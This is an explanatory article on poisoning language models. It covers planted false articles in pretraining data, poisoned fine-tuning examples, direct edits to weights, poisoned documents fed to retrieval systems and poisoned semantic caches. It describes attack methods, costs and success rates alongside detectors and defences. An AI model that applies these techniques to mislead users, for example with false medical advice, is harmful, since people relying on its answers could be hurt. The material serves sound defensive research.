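# Semantic and factual poisoning of language-model outputs: why token-level filters miss it and how facts can be checked

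## What is altered when an answer is poisoned

Factual poisoning is deliberate interference with a language model, or with the documents it draws on, that makes the model state something false. Semantic poisoning is deliberate interference that changes what an answer conveys through framing, emphasis or implication, whether or not any statement in it is false. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, has learned from a very large body of text how to continue a piece of writing. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) call attacks of this general kind "integrity violations", in which an attacker forces a system to work against its intended purpose and produce output that suits the attacker.

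The running example compares "Aspirin does not treat hemorrhagic stroke" with "Aspirin treats hemorrhagic stroke". Both sentences are grammatical, and their wording is nearly identical. A hemorrhagic stroke is bleeding in or around the brain, and aspirin slows clotting, so acting on the second sentence may make the bleeding worse. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, contrast text with images, where a researcher can call an alteration small if it changes few pixels. Text has no such measure, because an edit as small as inserting the word "no" can reverse what a person understands.

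### How a model writes, and what perplexity measures

A model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software picks one, usually a likely one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. After "Aspirin does", for example, the model assigns probabilities to "not", "treat", "help" and thousands of other tokens. What the model has learned about strokes affects the answer only by raising or lowering these probabilities. The software does not look anything up unless a developer has added a component for that purpose.

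Perplexity turns the same probabilities into a score for a finished text. For a text of n tokens, x_1 to x_n,

PPL = exp( −(1/n) Σ log p(x_i | x_1, …, x_{i−1}) )

where the sum runs over all n tokens and p is the probability that the scoring model gives each token after reading the ones before it. If a text of four tokens has the probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, their product is 1/64 and the perplexity is the fourth root of 64, about 2.8. If every token has a probability of 1/100, the perplexity is 100. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, took that figure as the border of gibberish. They counted a response as gibberish when its perplexity exceeded 100 under Llama-3-8B-instruct, an open model from Meta, which means, loosely, that the average token had a probability below 1%.

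The formula uses only the tokens and the scoring model. Both aspirin sentences are short and use words that often occur together, so both can score low, and which one scores lower depends on the text the scoring model was trained on. Token-level analysis is any check that uses only a text's tokens, their patterns or their probabilities, without consulting a source about the world. It therefore has very little information for detecting a poisoned answer.

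### Tokens, facts and meaning

An attacker can alter an answer's tokens, its facts, or the impression it leaves. Zhang and colleagues tested all three kinds of attack in one set of experiments. They trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) from scratch on 100 billion tokens of text, 0.1% of which they had written to cause a particular misbehaviour.

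In the crudest attack, the planted text trained the model to reply with random characters whenever the prompt contained a trigger, a string that activates the planted behaviour. Poisoned models produced gibberish for up to 100% of prompts with the trigger, but their answers to prompts without it had the same perplexity as those of clean models. This is an attack on the tokens, and anyone who reads the answer can see that it is broken. Inserting a fixed advertising slogan or a slur is also a token-level attack, since a list of forbidden strings will find it.

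Another attack, which Zhang and colleagues call belief manipulation, left the prose intact and changed the facts. They wrote 50 factual comparisons, each with the wrong answer as the target. The attack needs no trigger, so it can affect every user who asks about the subject. When the researchers asked a poisoned 7-billion-parameter model whether Texas is larger than California, it answered no and added false supporting details in a matter-of-fact tone. It gave Texas 121,500 square miles and California 126,500, when the real areas are about 269,000 and 164,000, and it wrongly said that Texas has the higher population density. The test of success was lenient, however. On questions kept out of training, the researchers checked only whether the model gave the wrong response a higher probability than the right one, so a model that slightly favors the wrong response counts the same as one that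 always gives it.

They used the same method on 50 pairs of products, for example to make a model prefer HP printers to Epson printers. The result is harder to judge, because a given sentence about which printer is more reliable may be true, false or a matter of opinion. The attacker has changed which brand all such answers lean toward. Fendley and colleagues, who reviewed 65 papers on poisoning, describe similar work. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov trained models to slant their summaries and translations toward a chosen opinion, which they called "adversarial spin". Chen and colleagues gave a model a political slant with only 100 to 500 slanted responses, and the slant carried over beyond the examples in the training data.

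In the aspirin case, an answer could mislead without containing a false sentence. A model asked about hemorrhagic stroke might reply that doctors often give aspirin soon after a stroke and that it lowers the risk of another one. Both statements are true for many patients with ischemic stroke, the kind caused by a blocked vessel, but a reader could wrongly conclude that aspirin is also safe soon after a hemorrhagic stroke.

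Fendley and colleagues divide attackers' aims slightly differently, into "concrete" tasks, such as inserting a specific word into the output, and "meta-tasks", where the output must satisfy a condition that takes judgement to assess. Gibberish and fixed strings are concrete tasks, while slanted summaries are meta-tasks. Insults are harder to classify because a word list can detect a slur, but recognising a politely worded insult takes judgement. The review counts insults as meta-tasks, with a score between 0 and 1 for how toxic the output is.

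### Planned and unplanned error

A model may output the false claim that aspirin treats hemorrhagic stroke even when no attacker is involved. Such unplanned errors are usually called hallucinations. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* lists hallucination and data poisoning as separate hazards. It describes hallucinations as confident but false statements, and poisoning as the introduction of malicious inputs that corrupt the model's behaviour. Vassilev and colleagues also draw the distinction by cause, and exclude inaccuracy caused by design or implementation flaws from the study of attacks.

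Some cases fall between the two. *Generative AI and health misinformation* describes models that repeat false health narratives from their training text and make them more believable by adding causal explanations, scientific-sounding language and moral framing. The people who wrote the original text may have meant to mislead other people without thinking about language models.

A reader cannot tell from a single answer whether an attacker planted a falsehood or the model hallucinated it, and the harm is the same either way. The difference matters when designing a check, because an attacker chooses the falsehood, can plant it wherever a topic comes up, and can test it against a known filter beforehand. Hallucinations are not prepared this way, so good results on them do not show that a method works against poisoning.

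### True of the world, or true to the source

Factuality is agreement with the world, and faithfulness is agreement with the source a user or system supplied. Suppose a clinic's software gives a model a leaflet containing the false sentence "Aspirin treats hemorrhagic stroke" and asks for a summary. A summary that repeats the sentence is faithful but false, while one that corrects it to "Aspirin does not treat hemorrhagic stroke" is true but unfaithful.

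In *Harmful Factuality*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how often models silently correct errors in a source text, which they call harmful factuality hallucination. In their example, a student's work describes Confucius as a US philosopher of the Civil War period. A teacher who asks for a summary needs to see that mistake, but a model that writes "Chinese" and "Spring and Autumn period" instead hides it.

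Li and colleagues took 1,000 Wikipedia texts and swapped names, places and similar items for plausible wrong ones. One procedure added random noise to the list of numbers that represents a word inside a model and then took the nearest other word, so that "Einstein" might become "Bohr". The other asked a language model for a substitute of the same type. The researchers then had several models summarise the altered texts, rephrase them and answer questions about them, and recorded whether the wrong item, the original or both appeared in the output. In the summarising task with the noise procedure, GPT-4o restored the original in 5.35% of cases. The smaller GPT-4o-mini did so about half as often, and Llama models showed a similar gap between large and small. The researchers attribute this gap to larger models holding more knowledge of the world and so overriding the source more readily.

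An altered item's position in the text mattered more than size. GPT-4o restored 11.81% of the altered items in the first quarter of a text, 2.35% in the middle half and 0.97% in the last quarter. Wikipedia articles tend to put their central facts first, so the importance of the early items may explain part of this difference. All the models date from 2024 and 2025, and the rates may not hold for newer ones.

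An instruction to use only the supplied text roughly halved the rate at which GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 corrected it. That is an improvement for a teacher, but it could well be worse for a patient with a poisoned leaflet, because the correction that Li and colleagues call harmful would protect the patient. Anyone who checks answers has to decide whether to judge them against the source or against the facts, since comparing an answer with its source will pass a faithful copy of a poisoned source.

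### Who can check, and what they can see

Vassilev and colleagues point out that different organisations often collect the data, train the model, host it and build applications on it. The developer trains the model, the deployer builds a product on it (such as a hospital's question-answering service), and the reader receives the answer. Some developers release the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine its probabilities, so that others can run and modify the model. Others keep the weights and offer access through an application programming interface (API), which lets a deployer's software send prompts and receive answers.

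Many deployers also use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software fetches documents for the model to use in its answer. When a user asks about aspirin and stroke, for example, the software searches a collection, perhaps the hospital's own guidelines, and adds the best matches to the prompt alongside the question.

| Who checks | Training data | Weights | Token probabilities | Retrieved documents | Text of the answer |
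|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Yes | Yes | Yes | In its own products | In its own products |
| Deployer with open weights | Only if the developer publishes it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deployer through an API | Only if the developer publishes it | No | Only if the service returns them | Those it fetches itself | Yes |
| Reader | Only if the developer publishes it | Only if the model is open | Rarely | Those the product shows | Yes |

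Access to the training data helps the developer less than it seems to. At the poisoning rate that Zhang and colleagues used, a training set of a trillion tokens would contain a billion tokens from the attacker, and they describe such sets as too large to verify fully. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* calls screening by medical experts impractical and prohibitively expensive. Access to the weights allows other methods, such as looking for the "spectral signatures" that Fendley and colleagues mention. These are statistical traces that poisoned data can leave in a model's internal activity, and they can't be found from text output alone.

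A reader with some technical skill can still compute the perplexity of an answer under a different, open model, as Zhang and colleagues did with Llama. This measures how predictable the text is under that model, but it does not recover the probabilities of the model that wrote the answer.

### Names for the same thing

Researchers have not settled on a shared vocabulary. Fendley and colleagues found that some reserve "poisoning" for altering the training data, while others also use it when the attacker controls the training procedure and hands the victim a finished model. They call the first data poisoning and the second model poisoning. Some papers use "stealthiness" to mean that an attack is hard to detect, and others use it to mean that the attack alters only a small share of the data.

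Their review covers only attacks that interfere with training, so it leaves out planting false documents where an already trained model will retrieve them, which other writers call knowledge poisoning. The nearest heading in the taxonomy of Vassilev and colleagues is indirect prompt injection, which covers attacks through outside material that a system feeds to the model. *Poisoning medical knowledge using large language models*, by Yang, Xu and colleagues, is about knowledge graphs built from medical papers. These are databases of facts stored as triplets (a thing, a relation, another thing), so the target of poisoning need not be a language model.

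Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024) use yet another name in *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* counts hallucinations among the results of data poisoning, which makes it harder to distinguish deliberate from accidental errors. Factual poisoning, as defined at the start, covers all of these whenever the model states a falsehood, whether the false content entered through training or retrieval.

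### How to read a detector's score

A claim is a single statement from an answer that is true or false by itself. A verifier is a system that checks claims against a source of truth. Given the answer "Aspirin, on sale since 1899, treats hemorrhagic stroke", a verifier with a medical reference should accept the date and reject the claim about treatment.

Suppose a detector examines 1,000 answers, of which 50 are bad. It flags 60, and 40 of those are bad. Its precision, the share of flagged answers that are bad, is 40 out of 60, or 67%. Its recall, the share of bad answers flagged, is 40 out of 50, or 80%. Its false-alarm rate, the share of good answers flagged, is 20 out of 950, or about 2%. Precision depends heavily on how common bad answers are. If only 5 of the 1,000 were bad and the detector kept the same recall and false-alarm rate, it would flag 4 bad answers and about 21 good ones,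 and its precision would fall to 16%. Precision measured on a test set that is half poison therefore overstates the precision to expect in a service where poison is rare.

Attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the system gives the answer the attacker wanted. Researchers decide what counts as success, as with the lenient test for belief manipulation, so two papers' rates may not be comparable.

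Many detectors give each answer a score, and somebody has to choose the cut-off for flagging it. The AUC (area under the curve) measures how well the scores separate bad answers from good ones without fixing a cut-off. It is the chance that a random bad answer scores higher than a random good one. If two bad answers score 0.9 and 0.4 and three good ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the bad answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.83. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Below 0.5, the detector tends to score good answers higher than bad ones, which would happen to a perplexity filter if the planted falsehoods read more smoothly than the unpoisoned answers.

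## How false content gets into a model's answers

A model's answer depends on the text it learned from, the weights that training produced and any documents that software adds to the prompt. Some services also reuse answers they gave to other users. An attacker can plant a falsehood at any of these points, and each requires a different kind of access.

### False articles in the training text

The largest stage of training is pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token across billions or trillions of tokens, many from the web. An attacker can poison this stage by getting false text into a dataset the developer will use, without access to the developer's computers or the model. Carlini and colleagues showed in 2024 that an attacker could do this by buying expired web addresses that a dataset still points to, or by editing Wikipedia.

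In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), Alber, Yang and colleagues simulated an attack on The Pile, a public text collection popular with developers. They replaced part of the text with invented medical articles and trained models on the result. Replacing 0.001% of the training tokens made a model more likely to repeat medical errors. NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, calls the increase in the risk of medical harm at that rate significant.

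In the paper's supplement, the researchers report that GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, wrote 50,000 false articles, averaging 600 tokens each, for less than $100. The articles read like ordinary medical papers but contradicted accepted practice. For a model trained on 100 billion tokens, 0.001% of the training data is a million tokens, or about 1,700 such articles, which would cost less than four dollars at the same price. OpenAI's safeguards did not stop GPT-3.5-turbo from writing the false articles. The researchers suspect that such safeguards depend too heavily on the alarming vocabulary typical of offensive text, which bad medical advice may lack.

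The main experiments used much higher rates of poison. The researchers trained one clean and six poisoned models with 1.3 billion parameters on 31.4 billion tokens each. The false articles made up 0.5% or 1.0% of the poisoned models' training text, or roughly 5,200 or 10,500 of the million or so tokens in each training step. The researchers also trained models with 4 billion parameters on 104.7 billion tokens. To test for harm, they gave each model the name of a medical concept and a word or two about its symptoms, risks or treatment, and let the model continue the text. They then read hundreds of the resulting passages.

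The poisoned models matched the clean ones on the public benchmarks that researchers routinely use to evaluate medical models, so a hospital choosing by exam results would have had no reason to prefer a clean one. One of these benchmarks, MedQA, has 1,273 English test questions from medical board exams. An exam that covers all of medicine has few questions about any one poisoned concept, which probably explains the matching scores.

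In a secondhand account, the software vendor Amplyfi says that prompt engineering, retrieval and supervised fine-tuning (further training on example answers) were not enough to prevent misinformation from the corrupted models. These models only continued text and had not been trained to follow instructions as chatbots are, so asking them to be accurate would probably have had little effect even without the poison. However, Alber and colleagues found that comparing the output with a medical knowledge graph caught most of the harmful content.

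They also sorted the parts of The Pile by how easily an outsider could add false text if someone collected the same material again today. Parts that reviewers, experts or governments check, such as the PubMed collections of medical papers, counted as stable. Web crawls, GitHub, Stack Exchange and user-written subtitles counted as vulnerable. The researchers counted Wikipedia as stable because its editors remove most vandalism, though they note that a false edit made just before someone copies the site could end up in the copy. Most of the medical concepts in The Pile come from PubMed, but Amplyfi reports that 27.4% come from vulnerable parts.

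### Comments on ordinary web pages

Alber and colleagues put the false articles into the training set themselves. A real attacker would have to get them past the developer, who discards most of what a web crawler brings in. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the chance of success for text that an attacker posts as a comment on someone else's page. They multiplied three probabilities:

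P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(comment captured) × P(page not filtered out)

For the first, they looked at 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that supplies most of the text in many training sets, and found comments on 3.4%. They replaced these comments with planted questions and answers, about 37 words per pair, working on saved copies of the pages rather than live sites. A standard tool for extracting plain text from web pages kept 71.9% of the planted comments.

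The pages then went through the filters that developers used to build Dolma 3, an open training collection. Rules about length, repetition and symbols let 28.8% of the pages through. An English-language filter passed 40.4% of those, and a quality filter passed 47.1% of what remained. The product of these three figures is about 5.5%, so the whole estimate is

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.00134, or about 0.13%.

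Pages with their original comments survived the filters at a similar rate, 7.2%. The filters score a whole page and do not check whether a comment on it is true. In one test, a page with a planted comment claiming that gravity does not exist in Australia still had a quality score about 300 times the minimum. The researchers also had a model revise planted comments over several rounds to help them survive the filters, but the survival rate did not rise significantly.

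Graf and colleagues note that 0.13% is about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in Dolma 3, which is 0.067%. The comparison overstates what an attacker could achieve, because reaching 0.13% of the crawl would mean trying every page in it. A more realistic aim is a fixed number of documents. Souly and colleagues found in 2025 that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a behaviour that a trigger switches on, whatever the size of the model. If 0.13% of attempts succeed, an attacker would have to try about 186,000 pages to get 250 documents into the training set. Spammers with automated tools can try that many, but 250 documents may not be the right target for planting a false belief, which has to compete with true statements about the same subject elsewhere in the training text.

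The estimate could be wrong in either direction. An attacker who skipped pages without comments would succeed about 4% of the time and would need only about 6,300 attempts. But many sites require an account. In a separate count of pages with comments, Graf and colleagues found that about 84,000 of 373,000 let visitors post without one, which would cut the 0.13% to about 0.03% for an attacker with no accounts. Sites may also run spam protection that does not show in a saved page. The estimate also relies on the filters of a single open project, and the large commercial developers do not publish theirs.

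Advertisements, another way to put text on other people's pages, did not work. The researchers examined over a million advertising slots in the saved pages and found no text advertisements, because browsers load advertisements only after the page has opened.

Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text into cleaner prose before training. Graf and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to rewrite several kinds of poisoned page. Random characters survived in 1.2% of the documents and a trigger string in 6.7%, but claims that one product or company is better than another survived in 65.3%. Rewriting therefore works well against poison that looks strange, but it leaves most of the planted claims in place, in cleaner prose.

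To test the effect of such claims, the researchers trained models of five sizes, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on web text containing planted comparisons of Citroen with Renault, Boeing with Airbus and Pfizer with Moderna. They measured how often each model gave the attacker's favoured brand a higher probability than its rival in otherwise identical sentences. A model with no preference would score about 50%. The experiment measures brand preferences, so it tests semantic poisoning more directly than it tests false facts.

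The table shows the scores before and after instruction tuning (the later stage that teaches a model to answer requests) when 0.1% of the training tokens were poison.

| Parameters | Clean, before tuning | Poisoned, before tuning | Clean, after tuning | Poisoned, after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 55.3% | 73.9% | 56.5% | 63.9% |
| 260 million | 53.3% | 73.0% | 54.8% | 59.7% |
| 1.3 billion | 52.5% | 71.5% | 51.3% | 54.0% |

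Before tuning, the poison shifted every model's score by about the same amount. Even with a hundredth as much poison, or 0.001% of tokens, the largest model's score was still affected, at 63.7%. Tuning removed much of the effect, especially in larger models. The smallest model kept about 40% of the shift and the largest less than 15%. When the poison was written as plain sentences, without labels such as "Q:" and "A:", no shift remained in the largest model after tuning. The researchers tested each pair of names on only 20 comparisons held out of training, so a remaining shift of two or three points is hard to distinguish from chance.

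That result makes the findings of Alber and colleagues harder to apply to a finished chatbot, since their models had no instruction tuning. But it does not show that tuning makes poisoned training data safe. Graf and colleagues cite earlier work by Zhang, Rando and colleagues as evidence that planted behaviour can persist through later training, and that work used larger models, with up to 7 billion parameters. Tuning may also displace a mild preference between car makers more easily than a false statement repeated in thousands of training documents.

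All of this controlled evidence about pretraining comes from small models that researchers trained for these experiments. Repeating them on a commercial model would require training one from scratch on poisoned data. Outsiders cannot afford to do that, and developers have little reason to publish the results.

### Poisoned examples in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning continues the training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples, often to adapt it to one organisation's work. An attacker who can supply or alter those examples can target commercial models too, because companies such as OpenAI let customers fine-tune some of their models. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, tested this attack on GPT-4, GPT-4o and several open models. They paired real patient notes with harmful advice that discouraged vaccination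 or recommended dangerous drug combinations or unnecessary scans.

GPT-4o recommended vaccination in 99.5% of test cases after fine-tuning on clean examples, but in 20.4% after fine-tuning on the harmful examples. Its rate of recommending dangerous drug combinations rose from 0.5% to 60.2%. For the open model Llama-3.3, with 70 billion parameters, that rate rose from 5.5% to 94.5%. GPT-4o was no more resistant than the older GPT-4.

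Yang, Jin and colleagues conclude that the poison hardly affects general medical ability, but their scores support this for only one of the three attacks. The version of GPT-4o that recommended unnecessary scans did slightly better than its clean counterpart on all three benchmarks. The version that recommended dangerous drug combinations scored 80.2% on MedQA, against 80.8% for the clean version, but it lost 6.5 points on PubMedQA, a set of questions about research papers, where the standard error was about 1.5. The version that discouraged vaccination lost about three points on MedQA and 3.7 points on another exam, MedMCQA, where the standard error was about 0.7. The larger losses are probably real, but someone without a clean version for comparison would be unlikely to notice them.

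Poisoning fine-tuning data takes far more poison than poisoning pretraining data. The harmful advice became more frequent as the poisoned share of the examples grew, and for two of the scans it levelled off only at around 75%. A few bad records in a hospital's fine-tuning set would not have produced these results. The attacker would have to prepare the set or be able to replace most of it. The largest values in the added weights of Llama-3.3 also grew with the share of poison.

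The researchers also got the harmful advice without training the model. When they put a malicious instruction in the prompt, GPT-4 recommended vaccination in 4% of cases, down from 100%. But such an instruction affects only the requests that contain it, and a deployer can find it by reading the prompt.

### Facts edited in the weights

Anyone who has a copy of a model's weights can change a fact in them directly, without training the model on a set of documents. This attack suits open models. A hospital may prefer an open model so that patient data stays on its own computers, and its staff would typically download it from a public repository where other groups upload modified versions. An attacker can upload an edited model there for others to download.

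In 2024, Han and colleagues did this by changing about 1.1% of a model's weights. The method relies on earlier findings that certain layers of a language model work somewhat like a lookup table. When the model reads the name of a drug, a layer receives a list of numbers k that stands for the drug, multiplies it by a matrix of weights W, and passes on the result, Wk, which carries what the model has learned about the drug. To change the fact, the attacker wants the layer to pass on a different list, v, that leads to the false statement. Adding a simple matrix to W does it:

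W′ = W + (v − Wk) wᵀ, where wᵀk = 1

Multiplying W′ by k gives exactly v. For another drug, with numbers k₂, the output changes by (v − Wk) times wᵀk₂. If the attacker chooses w so that wᵀk₂ is close to zero for other subjects, the rest of the model's knowledge stays nearly the same. Mathematicians call the change from W to W′ a rank-one update.

Han and colleagues tested the attack with 1,025 false biomedical statements, such as that insulin, which lowers blood sugar, treats low blood sugar. After each edit, the probability of the true completion fell and that of the false one rose, including when the researchers reworded the prompt. The edits also affected related text. After the researchers inserted one false sentence about nitroprusside, a drug that lowers blood pressure, into an open model called GPT-J, the model described the drug as a treatment for high blood sugar in several contexts.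 Editing worked better than fine-tuning the same layer on the false statement, both at producing the falsehood and at leaving other answers unchanged.

The edited models' perplexity on general text did not change. Measuring perplexity would reveal a carelessly damaged model, but not one with a single altered fact.

In a further test on the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3, the researchers wrote 1,048 false statements linked to questions from the US medical licensing exam. The edited model gave a different answer from the original in 36% of cases. This result is weaker than the others because most answers stayed the same, and a different answer is not always wrong. All the models they edited were open, as the method requires.

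### Documents that a model retrieves

An attacker can add a falsehood to a system with retrieval without touching the model. They only have to add a document to the system's collection, for example by editing a wiki that the system indexes. The falsehood takes effect as soon as the system has indexed the document and lasts until someone removes the document.

Most retrieval systems choose documents with an embedding model, which turns a piece of text into a long list of numbers (an embedding) such that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The software computes an embedding for the user's question Q and for each document T, and compares them, commonly by cosine similarity:

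S(Q, T) = E(Q) · E(T) / (|E(Q)| |E(T)|)

The result is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and close to 0 when they have nothing in common. The documents with the highest scores, often the top five, go into the prompt. The formula does not measure whether a document is true. The false sentence "Aspirin treats hemorrhagic stroke" is as close to a question about aspirin and stroke as the correct sentence, and may well be closer.

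A poisoned document works only if the retrieval software fetches it and its text then influences the model's answer. PoisonedRAG, an attack that Zou and colleagues published in 2024, handles these two conditions separately. Part of each planted document resembles the expected question, so that the software ranks it highly, and the rest states the false answer. The attack usually plants several documents for each question to crowd out the true ones.

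In *ToxicRAG*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) asked how much an attacker can do with a single document per question. Their documents present the false answer as news. Each one says that people used to accept the true answer, describes invented events that overturned it, and names several authorities that supposedly now agree on the false one. In their example, the question is who played Willoughby in the 1995 film *Sense and Sensibility*, and the true answer is Greg Wise. The planted document says that earlier cast lists named Wise, but that newly catalogued studio contracts corrected an old labelling error and film archives now credit Hugh Grant.

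The planted document's story gives the model a reason to disregard the documents that contradict it. If the other four documents name Greg Wise, they look like the cast lists that the story describes as outdated.

Lu and colleagues tested ToxicRAG on four open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, using 100 questions from each of three public datasets. The attack succeeded on 86% to 91% of questions from Natural Questions, 74% to 80% from HotpotQA and 61% to 63% from MS-MARCO. A version of PoisonedRAG limited to one document succeeded on 30% to 46% of questions from Natural Questions. Yet its planted document ranked first in the search results for 90% of the questions, compared with 47% for ToxicRAG. Once a document is in the prompt, its content appears to matter more than its rank.

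These rates are weak evidence of how the attack would perform on a collection of realistic size. Natural Questions comes with about 2.7 million documents, but the researchers searched only the 115 to 127 genuine passages that belonged to their questions, plus the 100 planted ones, so nearly half the collection was poisoned. HotpotQA had 200 genuine passages. On MS-MARCO, where the 100 planted documents were among 9,139 genuine ones, the search returned at least one planted document for only 66% of the questions, and the success rate was lowest. In a separate test, the researchers enlarged the HotpotQA collection to as many as 100,000 documents and found that ToxicRAG's success varied less than a rival attack's.

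The comparison between attacks is also shaky because each figure comes from a single run. ToxicRAG's lead over the best rival was at most 11 percentage points. But when the researchers later compared embedding models, the same settings that had given an 88% success rate on Natural Questions in the main experiment gave 71%. If matching runs can differ by 17 points, a lead of 11 could be chance. The researchers did not test any defence, and all four models are small by current standards. A stronger model might be less likely to accept a document that makes a point of explaining why other sources are wrong.

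### Answers that a service reuses

Running a large model is expensive, and many users ask similar questions, so some services keep a semantic cache, which stores earlier questions with the model's answers. When a new question arrives, the software compares its embedding with those of the stored questions. If the closest match scores above a similarity threshold, the service returns the stored answer without running the model. Otherwise, the model writes a new answer and the service stores it. Amazon's AWS, Microsoft's Azure and Alibaba offer this feature to businesses that build on their clouds.

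Wu, Wang and colleagues presented an attack on these caches in *When Cache Poisoning Meets LLM Systems*, at a security conference in February 2026. The attacker needs only an ordinary user's account. He sends a question whose embedding is close to that of a popular question, but adds text that leads the model to give the answer he wants. The service stores the question and answer. When someone later asks the popular question, the service returns the attacker's answer. In one of the researchers' examples, a parent asks whether aspirin is safe for a child and reads that a low dose is fine, when aspirin can cause Reye's syndrome, a rare and dangerous illness, in children recovering from flu or chickenpox.

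A poisoned cached answer can reach users even when the model's weights, its training data and the document collection are all clean. With retrieval, the model processes a planted document alongside others and may not repeat its false claims, whereas a cached answer goes straight to the user. Someone who asked the model the same question directly would get the right answer, so the fault is difficult to reproduce.

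Wu and colleagues report average success rates of 82% on AWS, 89% on Azure and 87% on Alibaba, although they did not know which embedding models the three companies use. In each attempt, the cache also held 1,000 other questions. A victim does not have to use particular words to get the poisoned answer. On GPTCache, an open-source semantic cache, the researchers reworded each of 20 target questions in 20 ways, and 95.7% of the rewordings returned it.

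A busy service would be harder to poison. If a genuine stored question is closer to the victim's than the attacker's is, the cache returns the genuine answer, so popular questions are partly protected. Caches also discard old entries. GPTCache keeps 1,000 entries by default, and Alibaba's cache deletes each entry after ten seconds by default, so an attacker there would have to keep sending the question. The researchers reply that an attacker can check whether the planted answer is still there and replace it, and that even occasional hits mislead people when many are asking.

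A stricter matching threshold does little to stop the attack. In tests, the attack's success rate stayed about the same until the threshold passed 0.95, and at that level the cache would seldom find a match for anyone. A perplexity filter, which checked the attacker's question for suspicious wording, caught almost all the malicious questions, but on average only 22% of the questions it flagged were malicious. Measuring the perplexity of the stored answer given the new user's question worked better. For one type of attack, this check caught 84% of the poisoned answers with a precision of 92%. It works when the stored answer plainly does not fit the question, but for an open question, such as which virtual-reality headset is best, a planted recommendation of an obscure brand reads as naturally as an honest one.

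Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity Is Not Validity*, explain why comparing embeddings cannot establish that two questions have the same answer. An embedding represents a question as a fixed-length list of numbers, which loses some detail. Adding a condition to a question can change the correct answer while barely changing the embedding. If a wrong match scores higher than a right one, any threshold that accepts the right one also accepts the wrong one. Their defence therefore uses the text of the stored question, which still contains the missing detail.

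They start from the observation that a poisoned question has two parts. One is a rewording of the popular question, which makes it match. The other is the additional text, which produces the false answer. If the software deletes the additional text, what remains should resemble the new user's question more closely than the whole did. For a stored question c and a new question q, they define

deletion gain = max over s of cos(E(s), E(q)) − cos(E(c), E(q))

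where s runs over shortened versions of c and cos is the cosine similarity. Suppose that a poisoned question has a similarity of 0.86 to the parent's question about aspirin, and that one of its shortened versions has 0.95. The deletion gain is 0.09, which is suspicious. Cutting words out of an honest rewording usually lowers the similarity, so its gain is near zero or negative.

Harmless additions such as "please answer briefly" also produce a positive gain, so the software runs a second check for traces of the deleted text in the stored answer. It finds a trace if the answer repeats words from that text or matches the shortened question less well than the original. The service discards the stored answer and runs the model again only if both checks find a problem.

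The researchers set their defence and several others to reject about 5% of legitimate matches, then compared them on roughly 2,400 poisoned entries from three attacks. The strongest alternative was a second language model that reads both questions and judges whether the stored answer can be reused.

| Attack | Success with no defence | With a language model as judge | With the deletion defence |
|---|---|---|---|
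| Fluent question of normal length, steering toward a wrong answer | 30.0% | 6.4% | 0.6% |
| The attack of Wu and colleagues | 80.2% | 23.6% | 2.6% |
| Injected instruction with text optimised to match | 91.6% | 0.0% | 1.4% |

The judge took 4.4 seconds for each match, which is too slow for a cache to be useful. The deletion defence took about 0.02 milliseconds, because the software computes the embeddings of the shortened versions when it first stores a question. The defence also worked fairly well against attackers who knew how it worked. Their most successful attack fooled the undefended cache in 58.7% of cases and the defended one in 8.7%. Text that blended in well enough to escape the checks was usually too weak to make the model give the false answer.

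The researchers also replayed real prompts from LMArena, a site where people compare chatbots. Even with a threshold of 0.90, only 15.8% of the matches were between questions that could share an answer. A semantic cache with an ordinary threshold can thus return many wrong answers without an attacker, and most of the matches that the defence rejected on this test would have given such answers.

Zhang, Yao and colleagues state that the method assumes the model answers any plain rewording of the target question correctly. A model poisoned during training would violate this assumption. It gives the false answer even to an ordinary question, so the stored question contains no additional text to delete, and the cache returns that answer to everyone who asks something similar.

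## Why token-level filters miss fluent false statements

A planted falsehood reaches a document collection, a cache or a reader as ordinary text, so an operator can run a filter on it at any of these points. The filters that need the least compute use only the tokens. Some search for known strings, some measure perplexity, and some compare the probabilities that two models assign to each token.

### How the filters work

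A pattern list contains words, phrases or templates, and software blocks any text that matches an entry. A template can cover many strings, such as every web address or every long run of symbols without a letter. Someone has to write each entry, so the list works only for strings that the defender has seen or can predict. In the aspirin example, a medical service needs all four words of "Aspirin treats hemorrhagic stroke" every day, so it can't block them individually, and a rule against the whole sentence would miss "Doctors give aspirin for bleeding in the brain".

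A perplexity filter needs a cut-off, which the operator can set by measuring the perplexity of a sample of clean texts and choosing a level that, say, 95% of them stay below. The filter rejects every text above that level. Its false-alarm rate will be about 5% on texts similar to the sample, and its recall is the share of poisoned texts that score above the cut-off.

Li, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *CLEANGEN*, describe a filter that works while a model is writing. It uses two models. The target is the model that the operator wants to use and that an attacker may have poisoned. The reference is a second, usually weaker model that divides text into the same tokens. For each token x_t that the target proposes, the software computes a suspicion score:

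s_t = P(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}) / P_ref(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1})

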